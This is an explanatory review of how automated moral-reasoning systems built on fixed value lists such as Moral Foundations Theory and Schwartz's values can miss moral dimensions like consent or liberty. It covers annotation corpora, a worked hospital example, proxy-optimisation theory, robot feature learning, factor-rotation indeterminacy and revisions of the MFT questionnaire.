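# Finding moral considerations that a fixed list of values leaves out: methods, evidence and limits in automated ethical reasoning

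## What a taxonomy of values is, and how it can leave something out

Automated ethical reasoning is the use of software to classify, predict or make moral judgments. A program may sort forum posts by the moral concerns in them, predict what share of people would approve of an act, or advise a user on what to do. Such programs usually work from a taxonomy of values, a fixed list of categories, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, into which their designers sort moral considerations. Psychologists wrote the best-known lists to describe how people think and differ, and computer scientists later used them as labels.

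A list like this can leave out moral dimensions, which are considerations that vary between cases and change how people judge them. A dimension is missing from a taxonomy if no category, or combination of categories, expresses it. It is an open question whether and how a system could find missing dimensions. A harder question is how to tell a real dimension from an artefact, which is an apparent dimension that comes from the method, the sample or the labelling and doesn't match anything people respond to.

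### Why designers fix the list first

The most obvious reason to use a taxonomy is that a classifier needs labeled examples, and people can label consistently only if they share a set of labels. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained 27 undergraduates for two months, kept the five best, and had at least three annotators label each of 16,123 Reddit comments using a coding manual. Annotators could instead write down whatever moral concern comes to mind, but somebody would have to group thousands of free-form answers before they could be used to train a classifier, and that grouping would be a taxonomy.

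A fixed list also helps with scale. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) presents a classifier of this sort because human labelling cannot keep up with the size of modern text collections. A shared list also makes scores comparable. The Reddit annotators used the same categories everywhere, so their labels can be compared across forums. A majority of them marked "care" in 418 comments from a relationship-advice forum and in only 39 from a somewhat larger sample of a forum on neoliberal politics.

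The last reason is auditing. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) propose that every test of a model's social or moral abilities should come with a short document stating which theory it rests on, which components of the ability it exercises and which it leaves out. They use empathy to illustrate the danger. If a test has only one scale, a model that responds to a distressed user with concern can get the same score as one that mirrors the distress. They did not measure this on real models, but the same reasoning applies to morality. A test that equates morality with harm between persons leaves out judgments that rest on honour or sanctity. An auditor can at least notice the omission if the list is written down.

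### Two lists, and a classifier that uses them

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) traces moral judgment to a small set of intuitions. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority, and sanctity (sometimes called purity), which concerns bodily and spiritual contamination. Its proponents regard the list as open and have since proposed adding liberty and splitting fairness in two. MFT dominates research on morality in language technology. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers from that field in *Values, Ethics, Morals?* and found that 49 built on MFT and six on the next most common framework.

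The rival list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* identifies ten values that he holds people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites tend to conflict. Schwartz (2012) refined the list, raising the number to 19. Unlike MFT, the list includes hedonism and stimulation, which a person may want from life but few would call moral demands.

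*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to sort text by such lists. It brings together 16 labelled datasets under four frameworks: MFT, the Schwartz values, a list of seven kinds of cooperation, and ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Its main finding is that models do better when one prompt covers all the categories. On the Reddit comments, the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses) rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity, compared with using a separate prompt for each category. This is probably because categories occur together, so a guess about one helps predict the others. Separate prompts recovered most of the gain when they included the model's guesses on the other four foundations.

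MoVa also identified liberty, which was not among the five foundations the researchers had used to develop it. On a set of short moral vignettes, it reached an F1 of 0.97, with a single error. This is good evidence that a language model can apply a new category once somebody has named it. The result doesn't test whether the model would have proposed the category itself, and the word "liberty" was presumably common in its training text anyway.

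One of the MoVa test cases shows that a list can miss something even when everyone agrees on the labels. A doctor can save a patient only by cutting off a part of the body, and operates even though the patient is unwilling. Human annotators and MoVa both mark a violation of the rule against causing pain. That label is reasonable, but the patient also refused, and none of Gert's ten rules mentions consent. The closest is the rule against depriving people of freedom, which covers this case only if an annotator reads it broadly enough.

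### What a missing dimension does to predictions

Suppose a hospital's software scores each case on harm and on fairness, and uses these two scores to predict what percentage of people would approve of the doctors' decision. Cases A and B get identical scores, but the patient agreed to the operation only in case A. Of the people who read case A, 80% approve, compared with 20% of those who read case B.

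The prediction depends on the two scores and nothing else, so the software must output the same number, *p*, for both cases. Suppose equally many people judged each. The average squared error is then

½ [(0.8 − *p*)² + (0.2 − *p*)²],

which is smallest at *p* = 0.5. The best available prediction is 30 points too low for case A and 30 points too high for case B. (The difference between what a model predicts and what is observed is called a residual.) More data do not help: another million judgments would pin down the 80 and the 20 more precisely and leave *p* where it was. If three quarters of the judgments concerned case A, the best *p* would move to 0.65 and the errors to 15 and 45 points. The 60 points between the cases remain whatever one does.

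Some routine checks would miss this. The two errors cancel, so the average error is zero. The software also counts as well calibrated, because exactly 50% of judgments approve among the cases where it predicts 50% approval. Someone has to look at the cases separately to notice the split, and even then the residuals don't show which consideration is missing. If the patient in case A were also older, age would fit the numbers exactly as well as consent does.

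The example depends on how the raters filled in the harm score. If they had treated an operation on an unwilling patient as more harmful in itself, the two cases would have had different scores, and the software could have told them apart without a category for consent. Finding out what a taxonomy misses therefore requires knowing how the people applying it use its entries, not just what the entries are called.

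### Absent, merged, too coarse, or unstable

Annotation projects sometimes record where their list of values may be leaving something out. Trager and colleagues gave their annotators an extra label, "thin morality", for comments that pass a moral judgment without clearly referring to any foundation. It was the most common moral label in the corpus, with 2,414 comments by majority vote, compared with 2,032 for care, the most frequent foundation. The label exists mainly for bare verdicts such as "that's just wrong", where the writer gives no reason. A comment whose reason lies outside the six foundations could get the same label, and the counts don't separate the two kinds, so they don't show how often a value was missing from the list. Annotators may also assign a comment with an off-list reason to the closest foundation or decide that it is not moral.

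Two considerations can also share one category. The original MFT list counts both the complaint that a company pays women less and the complaint that a lazy colleague got the full bonus as fairness. The first is about equality and the second about reward in proportion to merit, and they support opposite answers to a question like "should everyone get the same bonus?" The Reddit corpus labels them separately, but an older Twitter corpus does not. To train a classifier on one corpus and test it on the other, Trager and colleagues had to merge equality and proportionality into a single label. Merging labels is easy, but splitting the Twitter corpus's fairness label would have required rereading the tweets.

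A category may be too coarse even when it holds only one consideration, because it doesn't record a degree or direction that matters. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, trained models to find the 19 refined Schwartz values in news and manifesto sentences. Their source data recorded whether each value was attained or thwarted. Following earlier work, they recorded only whether the value was present, so a report that a town has become safe and a report that it has become dangerous can both count as "security". The line between coarse and merged categories is not sharp. For example, the refined list splits power into dominance and resources, and the old category could be called either merged or coarse. Finer lists are also harder to apply accurately. With 19 categories, several of them rare, the best combination of models reached an F1 of only 0.332, averaged over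 the values.

The remaining possibility is that a category keeps its name but changes its meaning from one setting to another, though this is hard to establish. One suggestive result comes from the Reddit corpus, where the best classifier scored 0.51 on authority in comments about American politics but 0.20 in comments about French politics. Rarity does not explain the gap, since authority appears in 7 or 8% of comments in both. Deference and defiance may look different when the subject is a French election. Or the classifier may have handled unfamiliar names poorly, or the American students who labelled the comments may have been less sure of their labels. A shift in meaning would be expected to lower the score, but so would many more ordinary causes.

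### Three things called a dimension

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "dimension", which researchers use for three different objects.

In questionnaire research, a value in a taxonomy is usually a factor. Suppose several hundred people rate thirty moral statements, and those who agree strongly with one statement about obedience tend to agree with the other statements about obedience. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such correlations by a few unobserved variables, called factors. A factor is at first a pattern of numbers, and a researcher names it after deciding what the statements that go with it have in common.

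In text classification, a dimension is a named category with a definition and a coding manual. The "moral dimensions" in the title of the Mformer paper are the five foundations.

In the study of language models, it can mean a direction. A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space. Researchers can test whether a concept such as harm can be read from these numbers by training a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. If it can, there is a direction in the space along which texts go from less to more harmful. The model may not use this information when it answers, even if a probe can read it.

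There are reasons to doubt that the three line up. Chen and colleagues ran MoVa on the questionnaires themselves and found that 4 of the 30 statements in the MFT questionnaire and 17 of the 40 in the one for the Schwartz values touch more than one category. One statement, that laws should above all ensure fair treatment for everyone, belongs to fairness, but MoVa was nearly as confident that it concerns authority. If respondents read it that way too, their answers mix two categories, and a factor computed from them may match neither. But a language model might apply the authority label just because the statement mentions government and laws, regardless of how respondents read it.

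### Discovering what people judge, and discovering what is right

"Discovery" also has two senses here, which follow the standard distinction Vida and colleagues draw between descriptive and normative claims. Descriptive claims report which norms and values people in fact hold, and surveys and experiments can test them. Normative claims are about which acts are right or wrong, and they need a different kind of justification. Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) is descriptive. Delphi is a well-known system that blurred the distinction. Its creators meant it to model people's moral judgments, but critics faulted it because its outputs were verdicts on right and wrong.

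If approval in the invented hospital example falls from 80% to 20% when the patient has not consented, that is a descriptive discovery about what affects people's judgments, and most people would add that consent really does matter. If approval had instead fallen by the same amount because the patient was a foreigner, the residuals would look exactly alike and the software would again be missing a dimension that affects judgments, but that dimension would be a prejudice. No statistical procedure can distinguish these cases, and for the same reason we can't settle whether there are several basic values by making a longer list of things people respond to.

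Research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, often leaves the term "values" undefined. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected papers that cite four of the field's most influential works and, starting with the most cited, read 94 that dealt centrally with values. By their count, 79% neither define nor describe values, although 90% treat them as measurable. In 82%, preferences stand in for values, typically by having a person or another model pick the better of two answers. The study also found that 91% do not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

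Readers can check an explicit list of values for gaps. For example, they can think of honour or consent and ask which foundation in Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) is supposed to cover it. A collection of choices between pairs of answers has no such list to check. The choices reflect the considerations that moved the raters, including any that no taxonomy names, but readers have to infer what those considerations were.

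The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Smart and colleagues are open critics of the field and their sample favours much-cited papers. Their annotators also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, which gives a low kappa of 0.22 after correcting for chance agreement (1 would be perfect). Still, Vida and colleagues had earlier found much the same using a different set of papers and a different scheme. In their set, 61 of 92 papers did not define the moral terms they used.

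## Formal results: what data can and cannot reveal about a missing dimension

In the hospital example, the only effect of leaving out consent was to make the predictions wrong by 30 points. The damage can be larger when a system acts on its scores, because its actions may change the things its list leaves out. A mathematical model describes when this happens. Other results concern whether data can reveal that something is missing from a list, and whether they can also reveal what it is.

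### What an omission can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and a machine whose objective, the proxy, includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). More of any attribute is better for the person. The attributes share a budget, so once it is used up, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

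Their example is a platform that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts at 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for diversity and well-being, which gives a utility of 16. The ranking algorithm counts only revenue and engagement, and it shifts the budget towards them evenly. Utility first climbs to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, so someone who checked the platform early on would see only improvement. The algorithm keeps shifting the budget because its proxy can still rise. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, diversity and well-being at 0, and a utility of about 14.1.

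The proof that omitted attributes end up at their floor is short. If one of them were still above it, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed budget on a listed attribute, and raise the proxy. So it had not finished. (In the platform example zero acts as the floor, since the squares of negative numbers use up budget too.)

Ending at the floor may be tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set. Diminishing returns can bring this about, for example if each further unit of revenue adds less and less utility relative to what must be given up for it. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far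 enough. If both hold, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level, whichever *J* attributes the designers listed. Without the compactness condition, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

Moral considerations probably don't meet all of these assumptions. The model requires that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something the machine can use. Asking patients for consent takes staff time, so a system rewarded for speed gains by skipping it. But a courteous discharge letter takes no more effort to write than a rude one, so the system gains nothing by dropping the courtesy. Attributes may also rise and fall together, as when a hospital that harms fewer patients earns more trust. The assumption that each attribute can fall very far is also questionable. Whether a given patient consented is close to a yes-or-no matter and can't keep getting worse, although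 the number of patients treated without consent can grow. Designers also usually stop, retrain or revise a system long before it has fully optimised a fixed objective. A classifier that only labels forum posts doesn't optimise anything in the world, though a second system trained to score well on those labels would.

The model also allows two remedies. First, the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to hold constant what nobody has listed. Second, the person can keep revising the list, each time naming the attributes whose increase would currently add the most utility per unit of budget. This raises utility as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reviews. With both remedies together, a list of two attributes is enough to reach the best possible state,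 provided the pair changes as the situation does. In this model, then, a short list does the most harm when it is also fixed, but revising it requires someone who can tell which unlisted attributes matter now.

### Noticing that the list has a gap

Roboticists have worked on a version of this problem in which the machine has to notice the gap itself. For *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot describes each path *x* by three known features, written Φ(*x*): the effort of the movement, the distance from the table, and the closeness to a laptop. A set of weights *θ* determines how much each feature counts, and *θ*·Φ(*x*) is the cost of the path. The robot's model assumes that people choose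 cheap paths more often than expensive ones:

P(*x* | *θ*, *β*) = exp(−*β* *θ*·Φ(*x*)) / Σ exp(−*β* *θ*·Φ(*x*′)),

where the sum runs over all the paths *x*′ the person could have taken. The number *β* measures how closely choices follow cost. At *β* = 0 every path is equally likely, and at a very large *β* the person nearly always takes the cheapest.

Earlier methods fixed *β* in advance and looked for the weights that fit best. Bobu and colleagues estimate *β* together with the weights. If the most probable *β* is below a threshold *ε* for every *θ*, the robot can flag that none of its hypotheses explains what the person did. (The weights must have a fixed length, because doubling them and halving *β* would leave every probability unchanged.)

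Suppose there are only two paths, with costs of 1 and 2, and the person takes the one with the higher cost. The formula gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^*β*), which is 0.5 at *β* = 0, 0.27 at *β* = 1 and 0.05 at *β* = 3, so the choice favours a *β* of zero under these weights. If the chosen path took more effort, was higher above the table and was nearer the laptop than the other, it has a higher cost under any weights the robot considers, since none of them are negative. Perhaps the person was keeping the coffee away from their own body, which is not among the three features. But if the path had been nearer the laptop and taken less effort, a large weight on effort would explain the choice, and the robot would have no sign that a feature was missing.

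When the researchers asked twelve people to give demonstrations that avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high *β* on the correct weights. When they asked people to protect their own bodies instead, the estimates concentrated on the lowest values of *β*, whatever the weights.

A faster version of the method handles pushes that people give the robot while it moves. It compares the force of each push with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If someone pushes mostly sideways when a light downward push would have brought the cup just as close to the table, they are probably trying to change something else. In a study with 12 participants, a robot that discounted such pushes ended up closer to the intended behaviour than one that learned from every push (*p* = 0.001), and it did no worse when the pushes concerned known features.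 Participants reported fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the robot as better at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because it had only learned to ignore pushes it could not explain.

### Why noise and a missing feature look alike

Careless demonstrations would also produce a low *β*. In the laptop test, where nothing was missing from the list, one good demonstration gave a peak at *β* = 100, but all 12 together gave a peak at about 1 because two people had strayed too close to the laptop. Demonstrations also looked noisy when the task was to keep the cup near the table, because most people lowered the cup gradually, while the best path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once. In that case more data helped, and all 12 demonstrations together pointed to the right weights.

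Repeated observations should help separate the two explanations, because careless errors should vary in direction, whereas a missing consideration should produce errors in the same direction each time. Someone has to examine the errors themselves to check this, since *β* is a single number that doesn't record direction. Even consistent errors could come from a wrong assumption about how people choose, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a missing feature.

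Correlated features cause the opposite mistake. In another test, the participants again protected their bodies, but from a different starting position, and some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too. The robot inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that people cared about the laptop. A longer list of features makes this worse, since some combination will usually fit a few demonstrations. The same could happen with a taxonomy of values. If patients who refuse treatment also tend to suffer more from it, much of the effect of consent will be attributed to harm.

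The formula also has a blind spot, which the hospital example brings out. Cases A and B have identical scores for harm and fairness. Suppose people must say which of the two decisions they find more acceptable, and 80% choose A. The model gives each case a probability of one half whatever *θ* and *β* are, so these answers leave the estimate of *β* exactly where it was. Comparing the predicted 50% with the observed 80% would reveal the gap at once. (With very large samples, researchers can also measure a simple model's residuals against a neural network's predictions.)

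### Teaching the robot what it lacks

Once the robot has flagged a gap, a person can teach it the missing feature through "feature traces", a method introduced in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020). To teach distance from the laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. A neural network then learns a function that falls along every trace, with similar starting values across traces and similar ending values. The robot adds this function to its list of features and returns to the correction that its earlier features couldn't explain.

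Traces are efficient because every pair of states in a trace counts as a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 pairs. Ten such traces, together with the comparisons between their endpoints, give 7,500 training examples.

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature that mattered. They compared the method with a neural network that learned the whole reward (the score for how well a path suits the person) from full demonstrations. The traces produced a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states. The researchers had to restrict the network's inputs to either positions or orientations, because with both it learned accidental correlations.

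Twelve people unfamiliar with the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were far better than random ones, and their errors did not differ significantly from those of the experts' features (*p* = 0.096), though with 12 people a real difference could easily go undetected. All twelve had a technical background and, more importantly, the researchers told them which feature to teach. No one has tested whether people can teach something they only sense while correcting a robot, and Bobu and colleagues expect trouble with abstract features such as comfort. Consent looks at least as hard to teach. A teacher could perhaps arrange medical cases from outright refusal to full agreement, but a person who can do this already has the concept, so the network would only be learning to represent a feature that the person had already discovered.

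Explicitly teaching a system the features it lacks may not be the best way to get good behaviour. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a method that received only a task demonstration and corrections in tests with simulated humans. When one or more features were missing, it outperformed both rival methods, including one that had first received ten demonstrations of each missing feature. A system may thus compensate for a gap in its list without producing anything an auditor could add.

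Recent extensions mostly deal with features that the robot can already represent. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) relies on the fact that features people consistently care about vary little across demonstrations, while features the demonstrations leave open vary widely. The robot names the uncertain features in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a study with a real robot, this recovered the reward better than random questions did. But the robot can compute how much a feature varies only if it already represents that feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) pursues the same aim by asking which of two options a person prefers. It assumes a list of candidate features, which may come from a language model given a description of the task. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*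 (2026) uses language to edit which features the robot considers. A language model could well suggest consent as a candidate feature for a hospital. That would be useful, but whatever produced the suggestion would then have discovered the feature, not the robot's learning method.

### Why a gap doesn't come with a name

Even perfect data may not single out what is missing. The clearest case comes from factor analysis, where an item's loading is the strength with which it reflects a factor. Imagine a questionnaire with two items about helping people who suffer and two about dividing things fairly. Here are two sets of loadings for it:

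| Item | Care | Fairness | Care versus fairness | Overall concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort the sick | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Protect the weak | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Share equally | 0 | 0.8 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Don't cheat | 0 | 0.8 | −0.57 | 0.57 |

If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two items is the sum of the products of their loadings. For the two items about suffering, the care and fairness loadings give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.64. The alternative loadings give 0.57 × 0.57 + 0.57 × 0.57, which is also 0.64 when the loadings are not rounded. For "comfort the sick" and "share equally", the care and fairness loadings give 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0, and the alternative loadings give 0.57 × (−0.57) + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0. The two sets of loadings also give the same correlation for every other pair.

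The right-hand columns are the left-hand ones rotated by 45 degrees. Any other angle would work too, so infinitely many descriptions fit equally well. If Λ holds the loadings and Ψ the variance specific to each item, the model implies the covariances ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Replacing Λ by ΛH, where H is a rotation, leaves these covariances unchanged because HHᵀ is the identity matrix. Münch, van de Wiel and colleagues (2021) give the same argument for their own model in *Semi-supervised empirical Bayes group-regularized factor regression*. As in the hospital example, more data wouldn't help distinguish between the descriptions.

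A single factor cannot produce these correlations. It would need sizeable loadings on all four items to get 0.64 within each pair, and then the correlations between the pairs could not be zero. So a researcher who started with one general factor of moral concern would learn from the data that a dimension is missing. The data do not determine whether to call it "fairness" or "leaning towards care over fairness". The first name suggests that people have two separate concerns, while the second suggests that they have one concern and a tendency to direct it towards care or fairness.

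Analysts usually choose by simplicity. Varimax, the most popular rotation, makes the squared loadings vary as much as possible, so that each factor has some large loadings and many near zero. In the table the squared loadings are 0.64 and 0 for care and fairness, and 0.32 throughout for the alternative, so varimax picks care and fairness. It would pick them even if people actually differed in overall concern and in leaning, because the correlations would be identical. Varimax also keeps factors uncorrelated, which is a strong assumption about care and fairness. Promax, another common method, drops that assumption. As *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) describes, Promax often takes the varimax solution as its target and looks for correlated factors close to it.

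Varimax has a better defence than tidiness. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020), Rohe and Zeng show that it can recover the true rotation if the factor scores have heavy tails, meaning that most people score near zero and a few score very high or very low. The extreme cases then lie along the true axes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the cloud of points is round and looks the same from every angle. As the scores get closer to normal, the amount of data that is sure to be enough grows quickly. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, equals 3 for a normal distribution, and the bound in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) contains a term that increases a hundredfold when kurtosis falls from 4 to 3.1. Whether answers about morality have the right kind of tails is an empirical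 question that the loadings can't settle.

### Separating factors without labels

Modern systems aren't limited to weighted sums, and their greater flexibility makes the problem worse. Machine learning researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers responds to one underlying factor, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture. They long hoped to get such representations by unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

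The proof starts with two or more independent factors and shows that there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet their joint distribution stays the same. A model built on the mixed factors can therefore generate the same data as one built on the originals. A method that has only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Rotation is enough to mix normally distributed factors in this way, but the theorem also covers distributions that change shape when rotated, such as uniform ones. Heavy tails can help identify the original factors in factor analysis, but they don't help when the model can transform its factors in arbitrary nonlinear ways.

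The theorem concerns arbitrary models, and Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions could exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images of shapes, cars and toys whose true factors were known. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, the arbitrary number used to start training. They also found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels. Nobody knows the true factors behind moral judgments, so a researcher who trains one network on dilemmas and finds a neat "loyalty" direction should at least train it again with another seed.

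### Assumptions and data that narrow the choice

Interventions can rule out many rival explanations. In the hospital example, age fitted the numbers as well as consent did, as long as the patients who agreed were also older. If a researcher presents the same case twice and changes only whether the patient agreed, age can't explain a difference in approval. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) applies this idea to robots. An ordinary correction changes many features at once, so the person instead moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, which leaves the object as the only explanation.

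Interventions don't remove the rotation problem on their own. Suppose a documentary raises every viewer's care by 1 and leaves fairness unchanged, so answers to the two items about suffering rise by 0.8. The rotated description also fits these answers, with overall concern and the leaning towards care each rising by 0.71. To prefer the description in terms of care and fairness, we have to assume that an intervention tends to change one real factor at a time. That assumption is plausible for a carefully edited vignette but less so for a documentary.

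Data from several environments can help, even without an experiment, when features that go together in one environment vary separately in another. The robot mistook concern for the body for concern about the laptop only where the layout let one path serve both. From the other starting position, the same instruction produced paths that concern for the laptop could not explain. Likewise, if older patients consent more often in one hospital but not in another, the second hospital's data can separate age from consent. Invariant risk minimization looks for relationships that hold across environments. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* suggests that this technique could help extend feature teaching to inputs with many more dimensions, such as images, but does not test it. Locatello and colleagues also consider it promising to let a system interact with what it observes, to tell it which examples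 share a factor, or to give it data that unfold over time.

A few labels can be enough. In the four-item questionnaire, knowing that "comfort the sick" reflects care and has nothing to do with fairness fixes the rotation, apart from the signs. But choices made using labels don't carry over well to other data and measures. Locatello and colleagues used labels to pick a method and its settings, then retrained with a new seed. On the same images and by the same measure, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. With different images and a different measure, this fell to 54.9%, little better than chance. And a consideration that nobody has named yet has no items to label, so someone first has to look at the cases the list handles badly and propose what they have in common.

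## Questionnaires and sorting studies: new categories found by asking people

Libertarians objected that the questionnaire for Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) ignored liberty, and other researchers objected that it treated two ideas of fairness as one. Psychologists changed the questionnaire in response to both objections, writing new statements and surveying more people.

### Liberty, and a group the list described badly

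By January 2011, nearly 12,000 American visitors to the research website YourMorals.org had identified as libertarians, roughly meaning that they wanted government to stay out of both business and private life. Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, compared their answers with those of liberals and conservatives. On the MFT questionnaire, which scores each of the five original foundations from 0 to 5, libertarians averaged 2.73 for care, against 3.68 for liberals, and 1.35 for purity, against 3.00 for conservatives. They also scored fairly low on the other three foundations. These scores alone would suggest that libertarians had weak moral concerns of every kind.

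Libertarians told the researchers that the questions missed their core value, so Iyer and colleagues wrote 11 statements about liberty and collected answers from 3,732 people. They analysed the answers with principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and found two clear components. An eigenvalue measures how much variation a component accounts for, where each statement contributes one unit. The two components had eigenvalues of 3.40 and 1.48, together about 44% of the variation in the 11 statements, and the next had only 0.74. Six statements reflected the first component, economic freedom, which includes the right of successful business people to enjoy their wealth. Three reflected the second, "lifestyle liberty", the freedom to live as one likes while respecting the equal freedom of others. Scores on the two correlated at only 0.27.

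Libertarians scored highest on both kinds of liberty. The researchers also grouped 3,094 people by their answers, ignoring political labels. One of the three resulting groups, with 354 members, scored highest on both kinds of liberty and lowest on all five foundations. In that group, 60% called themselves libertarians.

This is good evidence that the five scores left out something about these people, but it is less clear that they left out a single moral value. Some economic statements come close to restating libertarian policy, so their wording accounts for part of the gap of two and a half standard deviations between libertarians and liberals. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale, was 0.60 for the lifestyle statements, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. The Schwartz list also included self-direction, which is related to liberty. Libertarians,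 liberals and conservatives all rated it above every other Schwartz value, and libertarians rated it only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than liberals did.

Existing word lists for detecting the moral foundations in text had no entries for the new category, liberty, and a standard collection of 35,000 tweets had no labels for it. For *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty*, Araque, Consoli and colleagues (2024) had nine people rate each of about 8,700 of these tweets for liberty or oppression, and lacked the funds to have the rest rated. The ratings classed 82% of the tweets about Black Lives Matter, and 82% of those about the 2016 US election, as expressing one or the other. These shares may well be high because liberty is common in American political argument, but probably also because raters looking for a single value find it in tweets where they would never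 have mentioned it unprompted.

### What counts as a foundation

Graham and colleagues (2013) proposed five criteria for admitting a foundation to moral foundations theory. People must commonly apply the foundation when they judge conduct that doesn't affect them. It must trigger automatic feelings of approval or disapproval. It must be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must be evidence that humans are innately prepared to acquire it, and a robust evolutionary model must already explain why.

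Liberty meets the first criterion fairly easily. In preliminary ratings for *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts* (Landy and Bartels, 2017), people condemned acts such as forcing a daughter to study medicine about as strongly as selected violations of the other foundations. Iyer and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the second criterion. Libertarians scored higher than both other groups on a scale of reactance, the tendency to bristle at limits on one's freedom. However, the scale relies on self-description and concerns respondents' own freedom more than other people's. The liberty study doesn't address the third criterion, since it included only people raised in the United States.

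Answers to moral questions can't show whether a dimension meets the last two criteria, and a dimension can be missing from a taxonomy without meeting them. In the hospital example, consent would be missing even if no one had an evolutionary explanation for it.

### Splitting fairness in two

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) made the second revision, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit) for the second MFT questionnaire. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, describing the people psychologists usually study.) They cite critics who said that MFT had no place for concern about equality, and an earlier analysis of beliefs about justice that found the two concerns separable. They also argue that equality and proportionality are not opposite ends of one scale. A person can want hard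 work to be rewarded and also want less inequality, and a single score running from one to the other couldn't record both.

The old fairness scale had a low alpha (0.64) in the first of the new samples, as one would expect if it mixed two concerns. This evidence is not decisive, because the alpha for care was almost as low (0.66) and Atari and colleagues did not split care.

They settled on six foundations (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) before they wrote any items. They then drafted 116 statements and cut them down in stages:

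| Sample | Countries or populations | Statements tested |
|---|---|---|
| 840 | India, United States | 116 |
| 971 | India, United States, Iran | 90 |
| 1,549 | United States, Ecuador, China | 71 |
| 3,902 | 19 populations | 50 |

The final questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each foundation. Atari and colleagues conclude from the 19 populations that equality and proportionality are distinct. They also conclude, from a further 1,410 people in three populations, that the new questionnaire predicts other attitudes better than the old one. These samples are much broader than the liberty study's, but the researchers acknowledge that they reached only people educated enough to complete an online survey, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*.

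The work tested a proposed split rather than searching for unknown categories. When choosing items in the first three samples, the researchers ran factor analyses on one foundation at a time. Such an analysis can show that one statement about equality fits badly with the others, but it can't reveal a seventh concern. The new questionnaire also has no liberty scale. Software using its categories would therefore distinguish two kinds of fairness but have no score for liberty, the subject of libertarians' earlier complaints.

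### Do the answers support five factors at all?

Some critics doubt even the original five foundations. The creators of the first questionnaire used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure chosen in advance reproduces the correlations among answers. Five factors fitted better than a single factor, and better than two factors, one combining care and fairness and the other combining the remaining three foundations. Studies in several countries found the same, but Atari and colleagues note that the fit in all of them was well below the usual standard, which means the five factors did not describe the answers well.

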